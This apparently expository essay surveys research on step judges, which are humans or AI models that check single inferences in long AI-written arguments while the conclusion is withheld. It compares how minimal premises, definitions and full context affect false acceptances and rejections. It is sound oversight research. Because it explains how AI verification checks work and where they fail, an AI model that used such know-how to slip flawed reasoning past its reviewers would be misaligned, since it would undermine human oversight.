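# How much context a judge of single reasoning steps needs when the conclusion is withheld

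## What a step judge is asked, and what it can be shown

A step judge is a person or an AI model that assesses only one inference in a long argument. Researchers who study the oversight of AI systems are interested in step judges because they let many people, or many copies of a model, share the work of checking an argument that none of them could check alone. Some versions also withhold the argument's conclusion from the judge. The designer then has to choose what to show the judge instead, and that choice depends a good deal on what the judge has to decide about the step.

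Length is one reason to divide the work. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript, drafted by an AI model, with a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University called the paper "not written for humans". In October OpenAI released 722 more papers, on 372 open problems. Some of the papers are incomprehensible even to experts, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), and several have already needed retraction or amendment.

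Formal verification does not entirely remove the need for someone to read the prose. OpenAI supplied its Navier–Stokes proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper's argument, though Hansen thinks the code does reflect a different solution. Most arguments outside mathematics have no Lean version.

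A judge's lack of expertise is a separate obstacle. The research organisation Ought, which ran an experiment on judging arguments one step at a time, hoped that people unfamiliar with a field could eventually spot-check experts' arguments.

Some evidence also suggests that judging steps separately helps when the argument is short. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) collected 1,002 step-by-step answers by language models, most of them only three or four steps long, and had annotators label each step. They then had four language models judge the answers, once as a whole and once step by step, and combined the step verdicts. The combined verdicts did better for every model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, a score that averages performance on sound and flawed answers rose from 61.9 to 76.4 out of 100. The gain seems to come from catching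 flawed answers. That is partly built into the method, since one rejected step is enough to reject the whole answer, and about 80% of the answers in the test were flawed.

The conclusion is hidden because it may bias readers' verdicts on the steps. Someone who believes the conclusion may let a weak step pass, and someone who rejects it may find fault with a sound one. The verdicts would then depend on the conclusion they were meant to help assess. Even a true conclusion is weak evidence that any single step is sound, since models often reach right answers by bad reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a figure of 51.8% for invalid reasoning behind correct answers in one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

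### Claim, question and conclusion

Take a local authority that has to decide about a well. The argument before it runs like this:

1. A laboratory reports 12 mg/L of nitrate in a sample from the well. The limit is 50 mg/L. So the sample was within the limit.
2. The sample dates from dry weather, and nitrate in this well rises after rain. So a wet month may read higher.
3. Conclusion: do not approve the well before testing it in a wet month.

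The limit matches the World Health Organization (WHO) guideline. WHO's chemical fact sheet *Nitrate and nitrite* gives a value of 50 mg/L, chosen to protect bottle-fed infants. According to the same sheet, nitrate is less likely to fluctuate in well water than in surface water, unless surface water heavily influences the well. The rise after rain therefore has to be stated in the argument as a fact about this well, because a judge who relied on general knowledge might reasonably doubt it.

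A step is one inference, made up of some premises and the claim the arguer draws from them. The judge always sees the step's claim, such as "the sample was within the limit". The conclusion is what the whole argument is meant to establish. The question is the problem the argument answers, stated without the answer, such as "should the authority approve the well?" A judge can know the question without knowing whether the argument's answer is yes, no or not yet.

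The usual terms for the parts of an argument overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes long arguments as layers of inference, in which intermediate conclusions serve as premises for further conclusions, up to a main one. An intermediate conclusion is a step's claim, so keeping the word "conclusion" for the main one avoids confusion. Lee and Hockenmaier divide a piece of reasoning into query, reasoning trace and answer, which is close to the division used here, except that their query includes any evidence that accompanies the question.

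### Kinds of verdict

A judge may be asked whether a step's premises are true, whether its claim follows from them, or whether the step is relevant, meaning that it bears on something beyond itself. The second question is about the step's validity, which doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. Many informal logicians have kept such tests apart since the 1970s. By the standard described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant to its conclusion and sufficient to support it.

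An inference can be valid even when it relies on a false claim, as in an example from Jacovi and colleagues. The question is whether California or Texas has the bigger population. The answer gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and infers that Texas has more. The Texas figure is wrong, but the inference is valid. A judge needs an outside source to check the figure, but not the rest of the argument. It can check the inference from the two figures alone, whether or not they are true.

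Jacovi and colleagues divided their annotation this way. In one task, annotators went through the whole answer and judged the logic, taking all outside facts for granted. In the other, they compared single steps with paragraphs from Wikipedia. Jacovi and colleagues separated the tasks because, they say, the two ways of thinking can interfere with each other. The annotators who judged the logic could see the final answer, so even these labels come from people who knew the conclusion. They found 87.5% of the logical steps correct, while only 43.8% of the factual steps had full support in the retrieved paragraphs, though some of that shortfall reflects poor retrieval rather than false claims.

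Skill at one task did not carry over to the other, either. A fairly small model with special training in judging whether one text supports another scored highest at telling whether a paragraph supported a step (88.4) and lowest at checking logic (47.3). These models are old, but the difference between the tasks probably remains.

Relevance is harder to define, because a step can be relevant to one thing and not to another, and a verdict of "relevant" means little unless someone has specified what the step should be relevant to. Jacovi and colleagues describe it once as relevance to the final answer and once as relevance to answering the question. In the well argument, the claim that the sample was within the limit bears on whether to approve the well, but it doesn't support the conclusion, and taken alone it is a reason to approve. The claim is therefore irrelevant if a relevant premise must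 give the conclusion some support, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's account. It is relevant under the definition in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), where a premise is relevant if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion. That paper's taxonomy also has a separate entry for whether argumentation helps to resolve the issue, which amounts to relevance to the question.

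A valid step can also be useless. If a well's reading is 12 and the limit is 50, it follows that the two figures add up to 62, but the sum doesn't help anyone decide what to do about the well. Lee and Hockenmaier call the missing quality "utility" and define it as a contribution to reaching the correct final answer. A judge who does not have the answer cannot apply that definition as it stands.

Their survey also lists the criterion of coherence, which a step meets if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. An instruction to add 42 to 16 is incoherent if nothing earlier explains where the 42 came from. A judge who sees only selected premises cannot notice this, because the 42 is presented with the step as a given.

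Whatever the verdict, a judge can err in two directions. A false acceptance passes a flawed step or argument as sound, and a false rejection marks a sound one as flawed. (The more common term "false positive" is no help here, since some studies use it for the first error and some for the second.)

### Levels of context

A judge can be shown anything from the claim alone to the entire argument. Each row of the table adds something to the row above, and the cells give what a judge could then say about the first two steps of the well argument.

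| What the judge sees | "The sample was within the limit" | "A wet month may read higher" |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | Nothing useful: no reading, no limit | Possible, but doubtful for a typical well |
| Its premises | It follows: 12 is less than 50 | It follows: the sample was a dry-weather one and rain raises nitrate |
| Definitions and conventions | Whether the laboratory and the limit measure nitrate in the same way | Whether "wet month" means enough rain to matter |
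| The question | It bears on whether to approve the well | It bears on that too: the sample may understate what people will drink |
| All earlier steps | Nothing new, as this step comes first | The reading was 12 against a limit of 50, so only a rise to more than four times the reading would break the limit |
| The whole argument with its conclusion | The claim concedes a point against the conclusion | The conclusion depends on this claim |

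To assess validity here, the judge relies mainly on the premises and uses the definitions to check them. It can assess relevance to the question only if it has the question, but the question also helps it guess the conclusion. A judge that knows the authority is deciding about the well, and reads that a wet month may give a higher reading, will suspect that the argument ends in a delay. A leak is anything in the judge's context that lets it guess the hidden conclusion, and a step's own claim can be part of one.

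The levels overlap more than the table shows. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to identify the earlier steps a given step relies on. The prompt counts the question as "Step 0" so that it can be a premise too. This makes sense for an arithmetic word problem, because the question contains the numbers and a judge without it would also lack those premises. The levels are also not ordered by length, since the question may be one sentence while the earlier steps may fill a hundred pages.

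*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three model judges on mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. When a judge saw one sound step and the steps before it, it wrongly rejected the step in 10.4% to 29.6% of cases, depending on the model. When it saw the whole solution and had to locate the first faulty step, it reported an error in 40.4% to 54.9% of the sound solutions.

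The figures measure different things, so they don't by themselves show that extra context does harm. The solutions had a median of 13 steps, so a judge of the whole solution had about 13 chances to go wrong. A judge that wrongly rejected 10% of correct steps, with independent errors, would flag about three quarters of correct 13-step solutions. Compared with that, the judges that saw everything did rather well. The models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini) are also well behind current ones.

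Only a judge that sees the whole argument can assess whether steps are missing. The same three models were bad at this. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions, the models still gave the solutions an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

The last step of an argument is a special case because its claim is the conclusion, so no arrangement can hide the conclusion from the judge of that step. In the well argument, this step starts from the claims that the sample was within the limit and that a wet month may read higher. It also relies on an implicit premise, that an authority should not approve a well on a reading that may understate what people will later drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such premises among the things that anyone assessing an argument has to evaluate. A judge who sees the figures 12 and 50 can also object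 that "may read higher" does not establish "may read higher than 50", but a judge who sees only the two earlier claims, which contain no numbers, cannot tell how large the gap is between the reading and the limit.

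## Choosing which premises to show

Most steps in a long argument use very little of what came before, though a late step could draw on all of it. In one set of solutions to mathematical word problems, the average solution has about seven steps, and each step relies on one or two earlier items on average. A designer can therefore leave out most of the argument and still show the judge everything it needs. The main reason to do so is that irrelevant text distracts language models. A short list of premises is also less likely to leak the conclusion.

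Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, compiled that set of solutions and proposed a definition of a step's premises. The premises come from the question and the earlier steps, and they meet two conditions:

- A judge can check the step from these premises alone.
- If any one of them is missing, the judge can no longer check the step.

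Let F(s | P) be 1 if a judge can check step s from the set of premises P, and 0 if not. P is minimal if F(s | P) = 1 and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every premise p in P.

The first step of the well argument is that the sample was within the limit. Its minimal premises are the reading of 12 mg/L and the limit of 50 mg/L, since the judge needs both figures to make the comparison. If the designer adds that the sample dates from dry weather, the judge can still check the step, but the set of premises is no longer minimal.

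Whether a set is minimal depends on the judge. A chemist who remembers the limit could check the step from the reading alone. A step can also have several minimal sets. The last step of the well argument can rest on the claim that the sample was within the limit, or on the two figures behind that claim. Both sets meet the two conditions, though only the figures show how far the reading is from the limit. Mukherjee and colleagues want only the items that a step relies on directly, which here would mean the claim without the figures.

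### Finding the premises

One way to find the premises is to have the arguer cite them. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with GPT-3.5, using a format they call Natural Program. The model first writes out the facts in the question as a numbered list. It then begins each step with the numbers of the items it uses. In a separate call, the same model sees only the step and the text of the cited items, and decides whether the reasoning is right. (An arguer who chooses the premises may have an interest in the verdict, which is a problem of its own.)

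The citations are sometimes wrong. In one example the numbered list amounts to this:

1. March had 0.81 inches of rain.
2. April's total was 0.35 inches below March's.
3. The problem asks for April's total.

The model's first step cites only item 2 and correctly calculates 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches. But a judge that sees only item 2 has no source for the 0.81, so the set fails the first condition. With items 1 and 2 the judge can redo the subtraction, and it needs both. Item 3 would do no harm, but it isn't necessary, because item 2 already mentions April.

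Ling and colleagues count their judge's rejection of this step as a success because the step uses information that its citation leaves out. That is reasonable if the aim is a rigorous write-up, but if the aim is to find out whether the argument holds, the verdict is a false rejection, since the error is in the citation. Filtering solutions by the judge's verdicts slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, partly because it removed solutions like this one.

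The rainfall step also shows why leaving out a needed premise does more harm than including an unneeded one. Without item 1, a careful judge rejects a sound step, while a less careful one assumes that 0.81 is the figure for March and passes a number it has not checked. Mukherjee and colleagues add that the mistake affects every later step that relies on this one. With an unneeded premise, the judge still has everything it needs. The extra premise can distract the judge, which is the reason to trim the context at all, but one extra sentence probably distracts much less than the whole argument would.

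The person or model picking the premises should therefore prioritize recall (the share of needed premises that are listed) over precision (the share of listed premises that are needed). Mukherjee and colleagues measured both for six models. Each model read the question, the solution up to the step and the step itself, then listed the premises. It did not see any later steps, so a model can pick premises this way without knowing the conclusion. The table gives percentages for five of the models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

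| Model | GSM8K recall | GSM8K precision | MATH recall | MATH precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 86 | 90 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98 | 81 | 97 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95 | 84 | 89 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 | 66 | 82 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64 | 67 | 60 | 56 |

GPT-4o's misses add up over a whole solution, even though its recall looks high. An average solution contains about 11 references to premises. If the misses were independent, GPT-4o would find all 11 in roughly half of such solutions at its GSM8K rate, and in about 30% at its MATH rate. The true figures may be somewhat better, because some of the "missed" premises were probably unnecessary. The reference list came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and when two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with 4, typically because o1-preview had listed an extra premise.

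Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking separately whether each earlier step was a premise of the current one, which makes the number of calls grow with the square of the number of steps. On GSM8K solutions with correct answers, GPT-4o's recall rose from 94% to 99%, but its precision fell from 89% to 75% because it started to include premises of premises. That might be a good trade if missed premises are the main worry. But on solutions with planted errors, where a judge has the most to do, its recall fell from 95% to 79%.

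A third approach is to look for premises only when one seems to be missing. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that translates each step into a logical formula. If the formula neither follows from the established statements nor contradicts them, a model suggests further premises from the problem text or common sense, and the system keeps those consistent with what it has already accepted. In the rainfall example, this search could supply the figure for March. The added premises still need some separate check, since a premise can be consistent with everything accepted so far and still be false.

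### Whether fewer premises make for better verdicts

Ling and colleagues turned to single steps because GPT-3.5 approved nearly every whole solution it judged, accepting 97% of the sound ones and catching only 7% of the flawed ones. They then had it judge one step at a time, with either all the premises or only the minimal ones. They used 50 sound and 50 flawed examples from each of six datasets, and guessing would average 50%.

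| What the judge saw | Sound accepted | Flawed caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All premises, with a worked example in the prompt | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| Minimal premises, with a worked example | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Minimal premises, no worked example | 75% | 31% | 53% |

Minimal premises raised the average by 12 points, but the worked example raised it by 16. Without the example, a judge with minimal premises did worse than one with the example and all the premises. So for this model, good instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of premises. Most of the 12-point gain came from the judge no longer rejecting sound examples, and it still missed nearly half of the flawed ones. Taking the majority of several verdicts on each step hardly helped it catch more of them. On one dataset, going from one verdict to ten raised the share of flawed examples caught from 38% to 40%.

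The benefit varied between datasets. On GSM8K the average rose from 60% to 84%, but on Last Letters, where the solver joins the last letters of the words in a list, it stayed at 51%. Ling and colleagues suggest that Last Letters did not improve because each step depends on all the earlier ones, which makes the check harder. This also leaves hardly anything to omit, so the result is consistent with the benefit coming from removing irrelevant text. That support is weak, however, because the judge may have been bad at working with letters. With the worked example in the prompt, it accepted almost everything on this task, whichever premises it saw, and without the example it rejected most things, sound or flawed.

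Mukherjee and colleagues built a fuller procedure two years later, which has four stages:

1. A model lists the premises of every step.
2. A model looks at the step by itself, without the question or any premises, and checks only the calculations.
3. A model sees the step, its premises and the question. Its instructions are to take the premises as true and decide whether the step follows from them.
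4. A program goes back through the links between the steps. If a step has passed both checks but one of its premises is faulty, the program marks the step as having an inherited error. (Mukherjee and colleagues call this an "accumulation error".)

Suppose the laboratory had reported 120 mg/L of nitrate and an earlier step had miscopied this as 12. The step "12 is less than 50, so the sample was within the limit" would rightly pass stages 2 and 3, because the inference is valid. Stage 4 would mark the step as unreliable because of the miscopied figure. This arrangement suits a step judge well, because it has to judge only validity while the program works out which claims the argument can still rely on.

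The test set had 607 solutions, most of them with real or planted errors. About half of the faulty steps (741 of 1,505) had inherited errors. The labels again came from o1-preview, which was prompted to compare the solution with the correct answer, so the step verdicts were scored against labels from a judge that knew the conclusion. For comparison, each model also classified the steps in a single call with the question and all the earlier steps in view. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for four of the seven models.

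| Judge | GSM8K, all earlier steps | GSM8K, premises only | MATH, all earlier steps | MATH, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |

Mukherjee and colleagues summarise the gain as 6 to 16 percentage points. Their full results range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 17, with improvements in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, which did better when shown everything. Poor extraction of premises does not seem to be the main reason, since the model still reached only 56.5% with the reference premises from o1-preview. The main problem was that, when shown only the premises, it rejected about half of the steps in solutions that had reached the right answer.

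It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the shorter context. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Mukherjee and colleagues report that GPT-4o caught 48% of ordinary errors when shown all earlier steps and 55% when shown only the premises. For inherited errors, the figures were 13% and 45%. A program finds the inherited errors by following the links, so most of GPT-4o's improvement on them comes from that procedure. The model that saw all earlier steps also had to choose between four labels in one answer, while the premises-only method split the work into two narrow checks. Llama 3.1 70B improved more on ordinary errors, from 61% to 75%, but the split could explain part of that gain too.

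Showing only the premises also led to more false rejections in most cases. In MATH solutions with the right answer, where nearly all the steps are sound, GPT-4o labelled 98.6% of the steps correctly when it saw all earlier steps and 91.8% when it saw only the premises. If errors were independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one step in a solution with seven sound steps would rise from about 10% to about 45%. On GSM8K, GPT-4o got slightly better at recognising sound steps. In the older experiment, minimal premises had made GPT-3.5 accept more sound steps. Since the effect on false rejections differs between models and problems, designers would have to measure it for their own judge.

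Encouragingly, the choice of premises didn't have to be perfect. When GPT-4o used the reference premises instead of its own, its accuracy rose only from 76.5% to 76.8% on MATH and fell by a point on GSM8K. The largest difference was 3.5 points, on a third dataset. But the judge in stage 3 always had the question too, and in word problems the question contains most of the facts, so the rainfall step would have passed there even with the wrong citation. A judge without the question would probably lose more accuracy from a missed premise.

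### Tests with newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, and a current one may be much harder to distract. The newer tests change several things at once, so we can't tell from them whether it is.

In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) ran Natural Program on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The share of correct final answers rose from 53% to 73% with the ordinary version of Qwen3-Next-80B, but stayed at 83% with the version trained for long reasoning. A rival method, in which the model drafts questions to check its own answer, reached 73% and 87% respectively. This suggests the ordinary version gained from some kind of checking, not necessarily from isolating the premises. Final-answer accuracy is also weak evidence of how good the verdicts on the steps were.

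*When the Chain Breaks* includes a comparison with GPT-5 on 13 long pieces of reasoning containing 1,171 checkable sentences. One method listed premises as Mukherjee and colleagues do, translated the steps into formulas for a logic solver and looked up facts on the web. The other was a plain prompt that asked whether each sentence contained an error. The premise-based method found more of the errors (80% against 66%), but a smaller share of its alarms were genuine (31% against 43%), and it scored lower on the usual measure that combines the two (0.39 against 0.47). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the model that translated the steps could see the reasoning that led up to them, and the solver rejected a step for any small leap.

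The same experiment shows a weakness in tracing inherited errors. About 44% of the premise-based method's false alarms were inherited from another false alarm. In one case, the reasoning relied on the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers. The fact-checker found a similar statement on the web and mistook it for a refutation, which left 18 steps in a row marked as errors. A single false rejection early in an argument can thus discredit most of the steps after it. The system's display limits the harm by showing a step's own verdict in the fill of its circle and using a red outline if the step depends on a suspect premise. A reader can then go back to the first suspicious step and check it.

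The opposite can also happen, when a local judge objects to a claim that the rest of the argument still uses. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system in which many AI agents work on research problems in mathematics, a final reviewer reads the whole proof together with the local reviews. One of its tasks is to check that the proof doesn't tacitly rely on a claim that a local reviewer attacked or accepted only under a condition.

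According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), judges that read the whole solution remain a strong baseline in mathematics for deciding whether it is acceptable, but their limits become clearer when the reasoning is long or when someone wants to know where the error is. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model that read complete proofs found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid ones. The paper's step-by-step method catches subtle errors that such models miss, but it got stuck on one proof because the local context lacked a condition that specialists take for granted.

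*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) goes further and shows the judge the full problem and solution even when it is checking a small part, because a part judged in isolation can fail for lack of context. A judge can therefore have a narrow task, such as deciding whether step 9 follows, and still see the whole argument. Mukherjee and colleagues changed both the task and what the judge saw, so part of their gain may be due to the narrower task. Ling and colleagues changed only the premises, so a narrower task can't explain their 12-point gain, but their judge was GPT-3.5. If the conclusion has to stay hidden, the judge can't see the full solution, but it can see all the steps before the one in question. A fair test would give a current model the same prompt twice, once with all those steps and once with only the minimal premises.

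### Contradictions with steps the judge does not see

A judge shown only the minimal premises cannot notice that a step contradicts an earlier claim unless that claim is one of the premises. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small logic puzzle in which Adam, Beth and Chris are a doctor, a teacher and an engineer, in some order. The reasoning correctly establishes that Beth is the doctor. A clue rules out Adam as the teacher, so Adam is the engineer and Chris is the teacher. But the final answer lists Adam as the teacher and Chris as the engineer.

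Nothing in the argument supports the claim "Adam is the teacher", so whoever picks the premises to show the judge has to guess which ones the arguer had in mind. A natural guess is "Beth is the doctor" and "all three jobs are different". These premises imply that Adam is either the teacher or the engineer, so the claim is consistent with them but doesn't follow from them. A strict judge would reject it as unsupported, and a judge that only looks for conflicts would let it pass. Either judge would catch the error if the premises included the earlier claim that Adam is the engineer.

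In theory, if the given facts are consistent and strict judges pass only steps that follow from their premises, no two claims can contradict each other, and a separate search for contradictions is unnecessary. In practice, contradictions arise because judges sometimes pass bad steps and given facts sometimes conflict. Suppose the well argument also included, some pages earlier, the statement that the laboratory took its sample the day after a storm. The second step has as its premises that the sample dates from dry weather and that nitrate rises after rain, and concludes that a reading in a wet month may be higher. A judge who sees only these premises will rightly accept the step, which is valid, but someone who has read both passages knows that one of them must be wrong. Outside mathematics, many steps also make a claim only probable, and two probable claims can conflict even if each is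 reasonable on its own premises.

The SymStep method checks each new claim against everything accepted so far. A program keeps a grid of the values that are still possible for each person. Once it has accepted that Adam is the engineer, it crosses out his other options and removes "engineer" from everyone else's. It would then reject the claim that Adam is the teacher. Usmanova and colleagues point out that this tests only consistency, so the program will accept an invented claim if it fits the grid. Many invented claims fit early in a puzzle, when few values have been ruled out. A judge of validity would reject them, so the two checks complement each other.

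It is less clear how often the consistency check matters in practice. Usmanova and colleagues also tested a version in which the program gave the model a hint about which gap to fill next. The model solved all the puzzles in that test with hints and no checking, compared with 72% with checking and no hints. With hints, the model rarely made a claim that the program had to reject.

Rules that apply throughout an argument raise the same problem as contradictions. Zhong and colleagues tested their method on planning tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. If the robot moves forward into a forbidden square, its new position still follows from its old position and direction, so a judge shown only those premises will accept the step. Their method checks such rules after every step, whether or not the step cites them. With the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B, it succeeded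 in 89% of the tasks, compared with 68% for Natural Program and 60% for the model without any checks. The method also uses programs to redo the calculations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rule checks alone.

Models seem to be good at finding contradictions when they can see the whole text. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model judged 50 pieces of reasoning with planted contradictions five times each and caught the contradiction every time. When steps were missing instead, it noticed in only 28% of trials. Planted errors tend to be easier to catch than natural ones, as Mukherjee and colleagues found with their own test set, so the perfect score is probably too optimistic. Still, it makes sense to leave contradictions to a second judge and let the step judge work from its premises. The second judge needs all the claims but not the reasoning behind them, so its input is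 usually much shorter than the argument. If the conclusion has to stay hidden from this judge too, the list can omit the last claim.

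## Supplying definitions, conventions and surrounding text

A judge can have every premise that a step cites and still pass a flawed step, because a word or unit means something different in context. In the well argument, the unit could be the problem. Some laboratories report the mass of the whole nitrate ion, and others report only the mass of the nitrogen in it. Nitrogen makes up 14 of the ion's 62 units of mass, so a reading of 12 mg/L as nitrogen is 12 × 62/14, or about 53 mg/L, as nitrate. The limit of 50 mg/L applies to the whole ion, so the sample was over the limit if the laboratory reported nitrogen.

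The premise "a laboratory reports 12 mg/L of nitrate" then has two readings. If the figure refers to the ion, the claim follows, but the premise is false. If it refers to the nitrogen, the premise is true, but the claim doesn't follow. A judge that doesn't know about the two units sees a true premise and a valid inference, although neither reading gives both. The mistake also undermines the rest of the argument, since there is little point in waiting for a wet month when the well already fails in a dry one.

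Missing definitions are harder to notice than missing premises. If a step uses a figure that appears nowhere in its premises, a careful judge can see that something is absent. Nothing looks absent from "12 is less than 50". The two figures even seem to be the minimal premises, because the judge believes it can check the step from them. What it needs is probably a few words at the top of the laboratory's report, such as "results as N", and an arguer who overlooked those words won't list them as a premise. (A few omitted words can change the meaning of a quotation in the same way.)

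Ling and colleagues describe a similar failure from their tests of GPT-3.5. Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her father gives her 27 pennies and her mother gives her 19. The question is how many pennies she has now, and the answer is 17 + 27 + 19 = 63. The model's first step converts the quarters and gets 10 × 25 + 17 = 267 pennies, which would be right if "pennies" meant a unit of money rather than a type of coin. The step judge did not detect the mistake. Ling and colleagues say such ambiguities are common in real-world settings, but they don't count them.

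More context might not have helped. The model that wrote the step saw the whole problem and still misread the word, and the same model was the judge. The item that the step cites already mentions pennies next to quarters, which suggests coins. A definition would make the meaning clear, but someone has to notice first that the word is ambiguous.

A designer also cannot spell out everything. Ling and colleagues let a step use common knowledge without listing it, so a model can work out how many apples someone eats in November without stating that November has 30 days. They expect the judge to know this too, and to reject a step that gives November 29 days. This works as long as the writer of the step and the judge share the knowledge. Experts in a specialised field share much more, and the judge may lack some of it.

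### Unstated conventions in research mathematics

Mathematicians leave out a good deal that their readers already know. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, the independent researcher Yifeng Sun divides what a step relies on into three sets:

- Γ, the local context: statements from the proof itself, including some that the proof leaves implicit.
- Σ, outside knowledge: theorems and other non-trivial statements from the literature or from the consensus of the field.
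- T, the background theory: routine facts and rules of algebra or logic that writers usually skip.

If a is the step's claim, the step is valid in Sun's sense when

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢<sub>T</sub> a

The formula means that the claim a follows from the statements in Γ and Σ using the routine rules in T. Sun also requires the statements in all three sets to be correct. This is stricter than asking only whether the claim follows, because a step that correctly applies a false theorem fails.

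Sun illustrates the division with the step from "a² is even" to "a is even" in the usual proof that √2 is irrational. Γ contains "a² is even" and the unstated fact that a is an integer, Σ contains the theorem that an integer with an even square is itself even, and T is empty. A judge shown only "a² is even", without being told that a is an integer, would be right to reject the step, because a might be √2, whose square is even although √2 is not.

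Sun built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that splits a proof into steps and writes each one out in more detail, listing the three sets. It then gives the step one of three verdicts:

- VERIFIED: the detailed version is complete, and every outside statement has a proof or a precise source.
- FLAWED: the agent can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. The agent has to re-examine the fault, and it withdraws the verdict if the problem is only one of wording or convention.
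- OPEN: the agent has neither completed the step nor found a specific fault. Every step starts here.

The agent accepts a proof only if all its steps are VERIFIED. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or goes five rounds in a row without progress. An OPEN verdict on a step therefore doesn't mean that the arguer made a mistake, but the agent will not accept the proof if the step stays OPEN.

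Sun tested the method on 21 proofs by AI systems for problems from FirstProof, a research-level mathematics challenge. Experts had accepted 11 and found serious errors in the other 10. For comparison, Sun had GPT-5.4 judge each proof as a whole, both directly and through Codex, the framework in which the agent runs. Another version went through each proof sentence by sentence without listing the three sets. The table gives averages over three runs.

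| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent did not wrongly accept any proof in these runs. It failed to verify three valid proofs, and Sun attributes all three failures to unstated conventions.

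One of them concerns a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group (a type of continuous symmetry group). Researchers working on this problem assume that such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, but the general definition doesn't require this. The agent would not add the assumption itself and could not complete the proof without it.

The other two proofs answer a question about kernels, which measure how similar data points are. The problem says that the kernel matrix is positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on the diagonal. The proofs invert the diagonal entries one by one, which is impossible if an entry is zero. Experts see no difficulty because the kernels they use in practice have positive diagonals. The agent marked the proofs as FLAWED, although its re-examination stage is supposed to withdraw objections that depend on an unstated convention. This fits poorly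 with Sun's claim that the agent produced no arbitrary FLAWED verdicts on sound proofs, though the objection is correct about the text as written and is wrong only about what specialists mean by it.

Later, Sun gave the agent the assumption that the Lie group was linear and a sketch of a reference solution, and the agent accepted the proof. It raised two possible flaws but dropped both. It had raised one of them only because a formula it found online looked different from the version in the proof. Sun supplied the assumption and the sketch together, so we don't know whether the one-line assumption alone would have been enough. This matters if the judge mustn't know the conclusion, because a reference solution normally contains it and the assumption gives away much less.

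A judge also has to know which assumptions are temporary. The proof about √2 begins by assuming that √2 is rational and derives a contradiction from it. A judge who sees a later step without knowing this could object that it relies on something false. Sun saw the agent make a related mistake on an invalid proof about the same Lie group problem. The proof relies on a false rule for calculating a property of infinite spaces. Sun cut the text down to the part with this error, added the linearity assumption and ran the agent ten times. It rejected the proof nine times and wrongly accepted it once. But when it called the step FLAWED, its reason was that the claim contradicted the local context. That reason is wrong, because the step belongs to a proof by contradiction, where the writer is trying to reach such a claim. The verdict was right here, but an agent that reasons this way could reject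 a sound proof by contradiction.

These results are better evidence of which kinds of context are missing than of whether the method beats its rivals. Sun worked alone, and the set of proofs is small. Listing the three sets produced the same total as reading sentence by sentence, with one more false rejection and one fewer false acceptance. The agent could also consult the whole proof at any time, so its context was never restricted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps. Gemini's training may have included public discussion of FirstProof, as Sun suspects, but GPT-5.4's could have too, even though Sun discarded runs whose logs showed that the agent had come across FirstProof material.

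### Making a claim stand alone

Instead of handing the judge the surrounding text, a designer can rewrite the claim so that it makes sense without that text. Linguists and computer scientists call this decontextualization. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, define it by two conditions. Let s be a sentence in a context c. A rewritten sentence s′ is a valid decontextualization of s if:

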